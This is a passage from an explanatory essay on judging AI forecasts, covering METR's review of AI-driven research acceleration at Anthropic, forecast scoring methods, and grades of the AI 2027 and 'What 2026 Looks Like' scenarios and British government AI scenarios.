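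Anthropic's staff similarly reported in October that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but these answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, respondents reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even these figures.

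Those workers used the AI of early 2026 and mostly worked elsewhere, so their answers don't refute Anthropic's staff. But if labour had only doubled, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's equation, and overall progress would speed up by less. Someone who accepts METR's estimate and attributes most of it to AI therefore has to believe that researchers became enormously more productive. Outsiders could test that claim, for example by timing researchers on similar projects with and without the newest models.

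### Redacted evidence and a disputed threshold

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could point out where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it couldn't reveal what was missing. Anthropic had also refused a small number of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

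Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument for people who worry about the speed of AI development, but it is a better reason to withhold research methods than to ask the public to trust one group's reading of the evidence. Anthropic could let a second independent team read the full report and say whether it agrees.

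Critics also question whether METR can be a check on AI companies when it relies on them for access, though it takes no payment from them. During the project, one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and says its updated policy would require that person to step aside.

Anthropic had already set itself a signpost. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be, or look set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

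The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that may not include the fastest sustained rate. If the right baseline were 20% faster, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Anthropic's wording matters too. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

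### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider a long timeline if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also recommend tracking time horizons, scores on privately held tests and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them.

The first trigger needs to specify a success rate and which projects count. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's index to estimate that the best systems could do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The trigger is close by that measure but very far away by Naam's figure of 16 minutes.

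The second trigger could miss the change it is meant to detect. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. If METR is right about the pace, the rate of progress can double well before AI has taken over half the research. A better trigger would track the rate of progress as well as the share of work AI does.

Sarma and colleagues sensibly tie their triggers to reassessment rather than to a fixed response, and recommend relying on several imperfect signals. If the ministry had promised to open its scheme automatically when a model's horizon passed 100 hours, it would have had to choose between two ways of counting cheating for the model with estimates of 11 and more than 270 hours. But people can keep reassessing and never act, or reinterpret a threshold once they get close to it. The ministry could limit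 this by fixing review dates in advance, asking someone outside the ministry to judge whether a trigger has been met, and publishing its reasons if it leaves the plan unchanged.

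## How to score past AI forecasts fairly

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous public scorecard, lists this as a miss. Its main evidence is that the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's forecast was about how good the software would be, and the number of radiologists doesn't measure that. He may still have been wrong about the software.

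### A scoring procedure

A fair evaluation of past forecasts goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a source, such as every issue of an annual report, and take all the forecasts in it.
2. Decide how to read each vague forecast before looking up what happened.
3. Remove the forecasters' names and have several raters judge each forecast separately.
4. Compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a continuation of the trend at the time.
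5. Report how uncertain the result is, and how many forecasts were too vague to judge or haven't come due.

The first step keeps evaluators from picking forecasts that suit their argument. The second step is easiest to get right if one person decides what the forecast means and another looks up the outcome. "AI will write most code by 2027", for example, could refer to one company or to the whole industry. If both readings are reasonable, the evaluator can score both and say whether the verdict changes.

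Hiding names helps because raters may be kinder to forecasters they admire. When names can't be hidden, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest asking whether the prediction would seem more convincing if it came from Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Famous forecasts are hard to disguise. Two language models check the ledger's verdicts blind, but a model trained on news coverage will probably recognise Hinton's remark without his name.

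### The log score and the skill score

If an event doesn't happen, the Brier score treats a forecast of 99% and one of 99.9% almost alike (0.980 and 0.998). The log score separates them:

log score = −ln(probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

With the log score, lower is better and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores 4.6, 99.9% scores 6.9 and 100% scores infinity. This makes the log score suitable for questions about rare disasters, but one careless forecast of 0% or 100% can ruin a forecaster's record.

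Neither score shows whether the questions were hard. A skill score compares the forecaster with a baseline that answered the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. Suppose a forecaster answers four questions about AI benchmarks, and the first two events happen:

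| | Happened | Happened | Didn't | Didn't | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Trend line | 95% | 85% | 40% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The forecaster's skill, measured by Brier score, is 0.55 relative to always forecasting 50%, but −1.31 relative to the trend line. With log scores, the figures are 0.47 and −0.77. Her forecasts show some knowledge of AI, but simply extending the trend would have been more accurate. The evaluator has to draw the trend line using only data available when she made her forecasts, and choose the method before looking at the outcomes, because it is easy to find a line that fits with hindsight.

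### Three studies of old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examines how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. It reviews earlier studies and one he commissioned, which aimed to check at least 400 old forecasts. He found it hard to learn much of value from any of these studies. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. There was usually no baseline for comparison, and little sign that anyone had planned to check the results.

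The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which often distorted the forecast's meaning. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations first had those antennas in 1972. The main weakness of Muehlhauser's own review is that it was exploratory. It shows why the existing evidence is poor, but it can't establish how accurate long-range forecasts are.

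Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more encouraging result. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 judgements of how true the statements were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology counted if it had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special consideration to those who knew the field best.

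The average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study of 1967 forecasts for 2000 found a similar gap, and its author suggested that computing had followed steady trends already visible in 1967. That is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts that extend a trend in computing power, but less so for forecasts about robots.

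The main weakness is that Kott and Perconti counted only what the forecasters had mentioned, and so missed any important technology that nobody had foreseen. They also dropped vague statements and changed "it is possible, if research goes well" to "will". They had no baseline, so it is unclear how hard it was to score 0.76. The result also depends on what counts as accurate. The share of accurate statements is 81% if they must be judged at least half true, 73% if they must be judged more than half true, and 89% if it is enough that researchers are still making progress in the same direction.

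Kott and Perconti contrast their result of 76% with a 2013 study that found that only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at ranges over ten years. That study required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast had a window of six years on either side. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by the end date, however early it had appeared. Much of the gap between the two figures could come from this difference in scoring rules.

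Armstrong and Sotala started from a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950 and found 95 that said when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by 50 years, and about a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The two researchers concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

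Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions. Among researchers working on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding.

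Armstrong and Sotala couldn't measure accuracy because human-level AI hadn't arrived. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed had necessarily all failed, while a prediction for 2040 couldn't yet count as a success, even if it was a good one.

### Milestones that haven't happened yet

In statistics, a forecast of when an event will happen is censored if the event hasn't happened yet, because the forecast's error is only partly known. So far, all the predictions of human-level AI that have visibly failed gave dates that were too early. For smaller milestones, censoring can make it look as if forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late.

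Suppose a forecaster expects nine milestones in 2030, and they arrive one a year from 2026 to 2034. On average she is exactly right. But an evaluator who looks only at milestones that have arrived will see this:

| End of | Milestones arrived | Average visible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 3.5 years too slow |
| 2030 | 5 | 2 years too slow |
| 2032 | 7 | 1 year too slow |
| 2034 | 9 | None |

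At the end of 2027, both visible errors are "too slow" because the milestones forecast too early haven't happened yet. An article that year headed "AI keeps beating the forecasts" would be right about both cases but wrong about the forecaster's overall record. Waiting a few more years helps only a little, because the bias remains until the last milestone arrives.

One remedy is to count only milestones whose forecast date has passed. If the dates were medians, about half of these milestones should have arrived by their dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* used a count of this general kind for a 2016 survey and found six milestones forecast too early and six too late. Such a count is fair as long as it excludes milestones that have already arrived but whose forecast dates are still in the future. In the example, none of the dates has passed by 2027, so the evaluator has nothing to count.

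Fixed-date questions can be scored sooner. If the forecaster had also said how likely each milestone was by the end of 2027, all nine forecasts could be scored then, whether or not the milestones had arrived. Two of the nine arrived, so probabilities of about 22% would have been well calibrated. If she had said 2% for each, the two arrivals would count against her, but they wouldn't show whether her central date was too late or her range too narrow.

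Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, uses the whole forecast. Each milestone that has arrived is scored on the probability the forecaster gave to that year. Each one still missing is scored on the probability they gave to a later date. Compare two forecasters at the end of 2027. The patient one spread her probability evenly over 2026 to 2034, and the hasty one spread his evenly over 2026 to 2030. Their total log scores are:

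| | Two milestones that arrived | Seven that haven't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient forecaster | 4.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Hasty forecaster | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The hasty forecaster scores better on the two milestones that have arrived, but he gave each of the others a 40% chance of arriving by now. When all the milestones are counted, the patient forecaster is slightly ahead.

The method still goes wrong if the evaluator chooses the review date based on the results. People tend to review old forecasts just after a spectacular advance, when the forecasts are most likely to seem too slow. Fixing review dates in advance avoids this.

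### Twenty questions that count as three

A forecaster who does well on 20 benchmark questions may have been right about only one thing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey with questions on five benchmarks and notes that scores on mathematics and computer use rise and fall with those on programming and cybersecurity, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. A better model released in November would raise all of these scores.

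A common formula for the effective number of questions is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the forecaster's errors on them. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is 3. Adding 180 similar questions raises it only to 3.3, so the forecaster needs different kinds of questions much more than a larger number of them.

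Even when two forecasters answer the same 20 questions, a single year of fast progress can make the one who expected fast progress look better on all of them than the one who expected slow progress. Evaluators can group questions that depend on the same development and calculate the margin of error from the groups. It also helps to include several years, as well as questions about revenue or regulation, for example, which don't follow benchmark scores so closely.

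Long-range political forecasts have a similar weakness, because one rare event can change the scores of hundreds of them. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, he and his colleagues report that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. They also calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, but that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

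### When the test changes

Long-range forecasts often outlast the tests they refer to. One question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risks, and the organisers voided the question. The final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis was published. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

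The question can also change while a survey is open. The organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the survey opened, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on a programming test from 55% to about 72%. People who answered before the update worked from older figures, so an evaluator should compare their forecasts with a baseline from the week they answered.

The simplest rule is to use the version of the test that existed when the forecaster answered. If nobody runs that version any more, the evaluator can void the question, or estimate what the old score would have been and report both results. Either way, stating how many questions were voided and how they seemed likely to resolve makes it harder for an evaluator to quietly drop the embarrassing ones.

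### Forecasts that change events

Gordon Moore's forecast that chips would keep getting denser at a steady rate came true partly because the industry planned around it. Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since a company that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind its competitors. The forecast deserves its good score, but it is weaker evidence that extending trends works in general, because few trends have an industry trying to keep them going.

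A warning can help prevent the event it predicts. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI will cause a serious accident by 2028, and governments tighten the rules in response. If the accident never happens, the forecaster gets a poor score for what may have been useful advice. That score is still fair if the forecast was unconditional, because the forecaster should have accounted for how governments might react. The evaluator can separately check whether officials cited the warning, and can score any smaller predictions that came due before they acted.

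Many AI forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow development, which became harder to assume in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and in September the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models. Forecasters whose predicted milestones arrive late will be tempted to blame the pauses.

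A pause excuses a missed forecast only if it was long enough to explain the miss. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been, and a six-month pause leaves them almost two thirds shorter. These figures assume that the whole field stopped, but a pause at one company may not delay its competitors at all. A two-week pause at OpenAI therefore can't explain why a forecast was wrong by a factor of three.

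If a forecast stated a condition and the condition clearly failed, the usual practice is to void the forecast. For a condition such as "no substantial slowdown", this requires a definition of the term, preferably from before the event, and few forecasters have given one. Voiding can also bias the record. Companies are most likely to pause when their systems are advancing alarmingly fast, so removing every forecast that a pause affected would leave mostly forecasts about slow periods. People who had expected slow progress would then look better than they should.

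A reasonable compromise is to publish two scores, one that ignores the condition and one that drops the affected forecasts. Forecasters should keep the credit for any capability that arrived on time despite a pause. If a capability arrived late, the evaluator can estimate how long the pause delayed it and report how much of the forecast error that delay explains. If the two scores lead to different conclusions about who forecast well, the answer is not yet known.

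### Choosing which forecasts to score

As of September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one of those as a hit. Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Both findings could be right, because the ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and predictions usually get attention for being bold. The ledger won't include a researcher who gives a 30% chance of modest progress by 2029.

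Five forecasts are also far too few to estimate a hit rate. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. Six more forecasts were still open, and the ledger listed three of those as on track, so the hit rate could change a lot.

A list like this can leave out how likely the forecaster thought the event was. The ledger's single hit is a prediction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a dispute with another researcher, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%. Neither expected it to happen. Taking 16% as Yudkowsky's number, their log scores are 1.8 and 2.5, where lower is better, so Yudkowsky did better than Christiano but worse than a 50% forecast would have.

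The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every prediction it makes for the following year, which gives a much better record to learn from than a hand-picked selection. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. But the report's own staff wrote and graded the predictions, and they could have raised the 48% hit rate by making safer ones. Without probabilities or a baseline, it is hard to say whether that rate is good.

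### Backtesting with language models

Researchers would like to test forecasting methods without waiting years for results. One way is backtesting, which means giving a method only the information available at some earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This works well for a formula, which uses only the numbers it is given, but not for people. As FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out, nobody can say what they would have predicted in early 2016 as if they had never heard of Brexit.

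Language models have the same problem, because their training text includes the outcomes. Telling a model to ignore everything after a cutoff date isn't enough. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. It proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking when each became known, and basing the forecast only on claims verified to predate the cutoff.

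A simpler approach is to ask only about events after the model's training ended. But a good forecaster also reads the news, and a search engine can reveal the answer even when set to show only old pages, because publishers update old articles and the ranking of results can reflect later events. FutureSearch therefore saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question at the time, and later lets its models search only those.

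The choice of questions can leak the answer too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters then write less about it, so questions generated from later news will rarely ask how the company did the following year. A model could learn that a question about a company's results suggests the company survived. Real forecasters, working from questions written in advance, would not have had this clue. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed any of the possible answers.

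These leaks may explain why backtests have made AI forecasters look so good. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters come from backtests, and that live tests haven't reliably reproduced those results. In May 2026, Metaculus's top human forecasters still outperformed every individual AI system on questions about future events, though the systems were improving.

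The method has a more basic limit for long-range forecasts, because a model whose training ended in 2025 can be tested fairly on only a year or so of later events. Its results on those events reveal little about the accuracy of its forecasts for 2035. FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model only on text written before 2020 and see whether it could predict events like the Covid-19 pandemic. Testing ten-year forecasts of AI today would require training text that stops in 2016, before researchers invented the design that nearly all current language models use.

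## How to grade a scenario against events

Brier and log scores require a probability for each event. A scenario contains many events, usually without probabilities, and its author doesn't expect all of them to happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, there is about a 35% chance that all ten happen and a 39% chance that exactly one fails. At least one step will therefore fail about two times in three, even if the author judged every probability correctly.

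In most real scenarios, the steps depend on one another. If each step needs the one before it, an early failure makes every later step fail too, and an evaluator who counts each of those as a separate miss is counting one mistake several times.

### The most likely course and the median

An author can write the story she thinks most likely and still expect events to go more slowly. Suppose she gives these probabilities for the year in which AI takes over AI research:

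| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 35% |

A forecaster sets her scenario in 2027 because she thinks that is the most likely year for the event. But her median is 2029, and she sees a 75% chance that the event will happen after 2027. If it happens in 2029, readers will say her scenario was two years off, although her median was right.

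*AI 2027* described faster progress than Kokotajlo's median forecast, which had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario way off and registered rival predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". One of the scenario's authors commented that he agreed with most of these predictions as a median case. He said *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly. Slower progress than in *AI 2027* therefore doesn't show that his own forecast was too fast.

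### Four measures

Evaluators can grade a scenario in at least four ways:

| Measure | What the evaluator does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims borne out | Lists the claims and counts those that came true | How hard or important each claim was |
| Pace ratio | Divides the time the scenario allowed by the time events took | Whether events are following the same course at all |
| Range of a set | Checks whether events fell between the scenarios | How wide the range was |
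| Causes | Checks whether events happened for the stated reasons | Whether the timing was right |

The share of claims that come true depends on how the evaluator counts partly correct ones. The State of AI Report scores 48% by its own grading if only fully correct predictions count, and 57% if partly correct ones count as half.

For a single event, the pace ratio is the time the scenario allowed divided by the time the event took. If a scenario allowed 12 months and the event took 16, the pace was 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. If the event still hasn't happened after 20 months, the forecast is censored, and the evaluator knows only that the pace is below 60%. For a growing quantity such as revenue, the evaluator finds the date by which it should have reached today's level under the scenario, then divides the time from the scenario's start to that date by the time that has actually passed since the start.

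A pace ratio can change even when the speed of progress doesn't. Suppose a scenario starts from a figure that is three months too far ahead, and progress then continues at exactly the scenario's rate. After 9 months, events have reached the scenario's 6-month point, so the pace ratio is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. After 16 months, it is 13 ÷ 16, or 81%. The ratio rises only because the same three-month error is a smaller share of a longer period.

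### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked 15 numerical predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
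| Growth in computing power | | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so the best system made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction and valuation was well behind it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo reported an overall pace of about 65%. They first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Combining all 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only 53% for the mean to be 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought computing power was less informative about AI progress than measures of capability, which is a sensible reason for choosing the method that gave the lower grade.

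METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the project had circulated, which contained an error. People who read the graph in 2025 would therefore reasonably call the forecast too fast, even though the people who ran the model would call it accurate.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Its author thought the most important part of the scenario was how much AI speeds up AI research, where Lifland and Kokotajlo had given themselves just 17%. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this speedup had grown about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project has explained that the scenario was written before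 METR published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down in early 2025.

If Kokotajlo is right, the 17% is mostly an error about the starting point, like the three-month error above, and it should shrink with time. But it was still an important factual error, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as the project estimated in November, this measure has probably caught up with the scenario. By Tadepalli's much lower figures, it is still far behind.

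Lifland said in the same discussion that by spring 2026 revenue was further ahead and valuation was about on trend. *AI 2027* had the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader objected that OpenAI's official valuation was only $852 billion, but Lifland put more trust in private trading, where OpenAI and Anthropic had slightly exceeded $1 trillion. Because valuations differ by source, even a forecast in dollars needs a rule about which source to use.

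### From 65% to 70–90%

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The group had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and had begun grading AI's help with research separately for public systems and companies' internal ones.

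Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a record of the scenario's accuracy should keep them, since the SWE-bench prediction is just as wrong as it was in February. Removing them also means that the two grades can't show exactly how much progress sped up. If they were comparable, a rise from 65% after nine months to 75% after sixteen would mean that events had moved at about 88% of the scenario's pace in between.

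The authors also use the pace to forecast. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. He moved his own forecast one month earlier as a result. In February, the two authors had calculated that at a steady 65%, progress from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes one year in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

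These calculations assume that events will follow the scenario, only faster or slower. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and one of sudden, enormous change after it, and that the first doesn't imply the second. This is the most serious limit on the grades, because nearly everything graded so far belongs to the first story, and many people who reject the second would have predicted something similar for 2025. According to Second Thoughts, the rival views make much the same predictions until AI is very powerful. Lifland expects useful evidence sooner, though he and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

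### Claims without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared but struggled to attract widespread use. But some claims were easy to get right. They admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when the scenario came out.

Other claims are hard to grade. The scenario put one American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and the authors estimated the real lead at 0 to 2 months without naming the leader. One reader objected that different companies now lead in different areas, so there may be no single leader to measure. Another reader, commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo, pointed out that nobody can check a company's claim that its model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

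The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", did worse. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, and Lifland and colleagues thought they would have heard about this if it had happened. They also concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the level of security the scenario described. However, the best Chinese systems seemed to be about as far behind as predicted, at roughly four months on the Epoch index compared with six in the scenario.

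The authors' largest numerical miss was public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they felt people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. One reader trusted the survey more, because the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One author accepted the point that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of pace. Leaving it out would have raised the estimate.

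The authors chose the measures, the averaging method and most of the verdicts. They don't seem to have favoured themselves much, but someone else might have chosen differently on nearly every point above. An outside team could grade the scenario's predictions for 2026 by rules it publishes before looking at the results.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario describing each year from 2022 to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to *AI 2027*, wrote "He got it all right", then listed some exceptions.

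*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Right, as a share | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 67% |

One would expect this decline in a story where each year builds on the last. The evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. Kokotajlo was clearly wrong only on the more ambitious claims, those rated 3 or higher.

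This assessment is rough because the evaluator spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Another evaluator could easily reach different verdicts. For example, the scenario claimed that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but it never defined "substantially". The evaluator listed this claim among the most impressive, while Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models.

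Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about the essay early in the last year it covers. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how quickly the industry would build new chip factories. He also said he had basically been wrong to expect AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political camps, though he found the effects of propaganda very hard to measure.

A high pace ratio isn't a good grade, because it means an event happened much earlier than the scenario predicted. For example, the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the scenario had predicted this for mid-2024. The pace ratio is more than 200%, yet an exporter who had planned around the scenario would have been unprepared.

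The scenario is best known for correctly predicting that useful AI agents would arrive in 2025, but it was wrong about the cause. Kokotajlo expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The companies instead used specially built exercises in coding, mathematics and web research. The mistake matters because he drew further predictions from it, such as that the AI assistants of 2026 would play video games with their users. He hadn't considered how expensive it would be to process the images or how little revenue the feature would bring.

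For 2026, the story also had hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots, which Kokotajlo says was too low. It also called 2026 "the age of the AI assistant", which he and Collier both considered right. This is an impressive record for an essay from 2021. But Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years, and people discuss the essay partly because it did well, so a fair test of the method would include every detailed AI scenario written at about that time.

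### The first British scenarios

Evaluators need a different approach for a scenario set, whose builders don't expect any single story to come true. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the five scenarios that the Office wrote in 2023, quickly, for that November's AI Safety Summit. It scored each from 1 to 5 on five scales:

| | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
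|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

It is too early for a final grade because the scenarios describe 2030, but events have already overtaken one of them, AI Disappoints. In that scenario, AI improves only somewhat by 2030, and the large companies are just moving beyond advanced generative AI. The 2026 edition from the Government Office for Science describes systems that already act with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain fields. Investors could still lose interest, but capability has passed the scenario's 2030 level four years early.

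Losing one scenario doesn't make the set a failure, since a good set should lose members as evidence comes in. The revisions in the 2026 edition say more about what the Office had got wrong or left out:

| | Written in 2023 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest progress | AI somewhat better than in the early 2020s | AI substantially better than in 2026 |
| Effect on jobs | Part of the scale for use | A separate scale |
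| Shortages of chips or data | Grouped with ownership and access | Grouped with capability |
| Largely favourable future | Left out on purpose | Augmented Growth |

The slowest scenario scores 1 for capability in both editions, but the Office raised the level of capability that a 1 represents. This is the largest change between the editions, and someone who compared only the scores would miss it. It keeps the scenarios useful for planning, but an evaluator has to read the old descriptions to see that the old range started too low.

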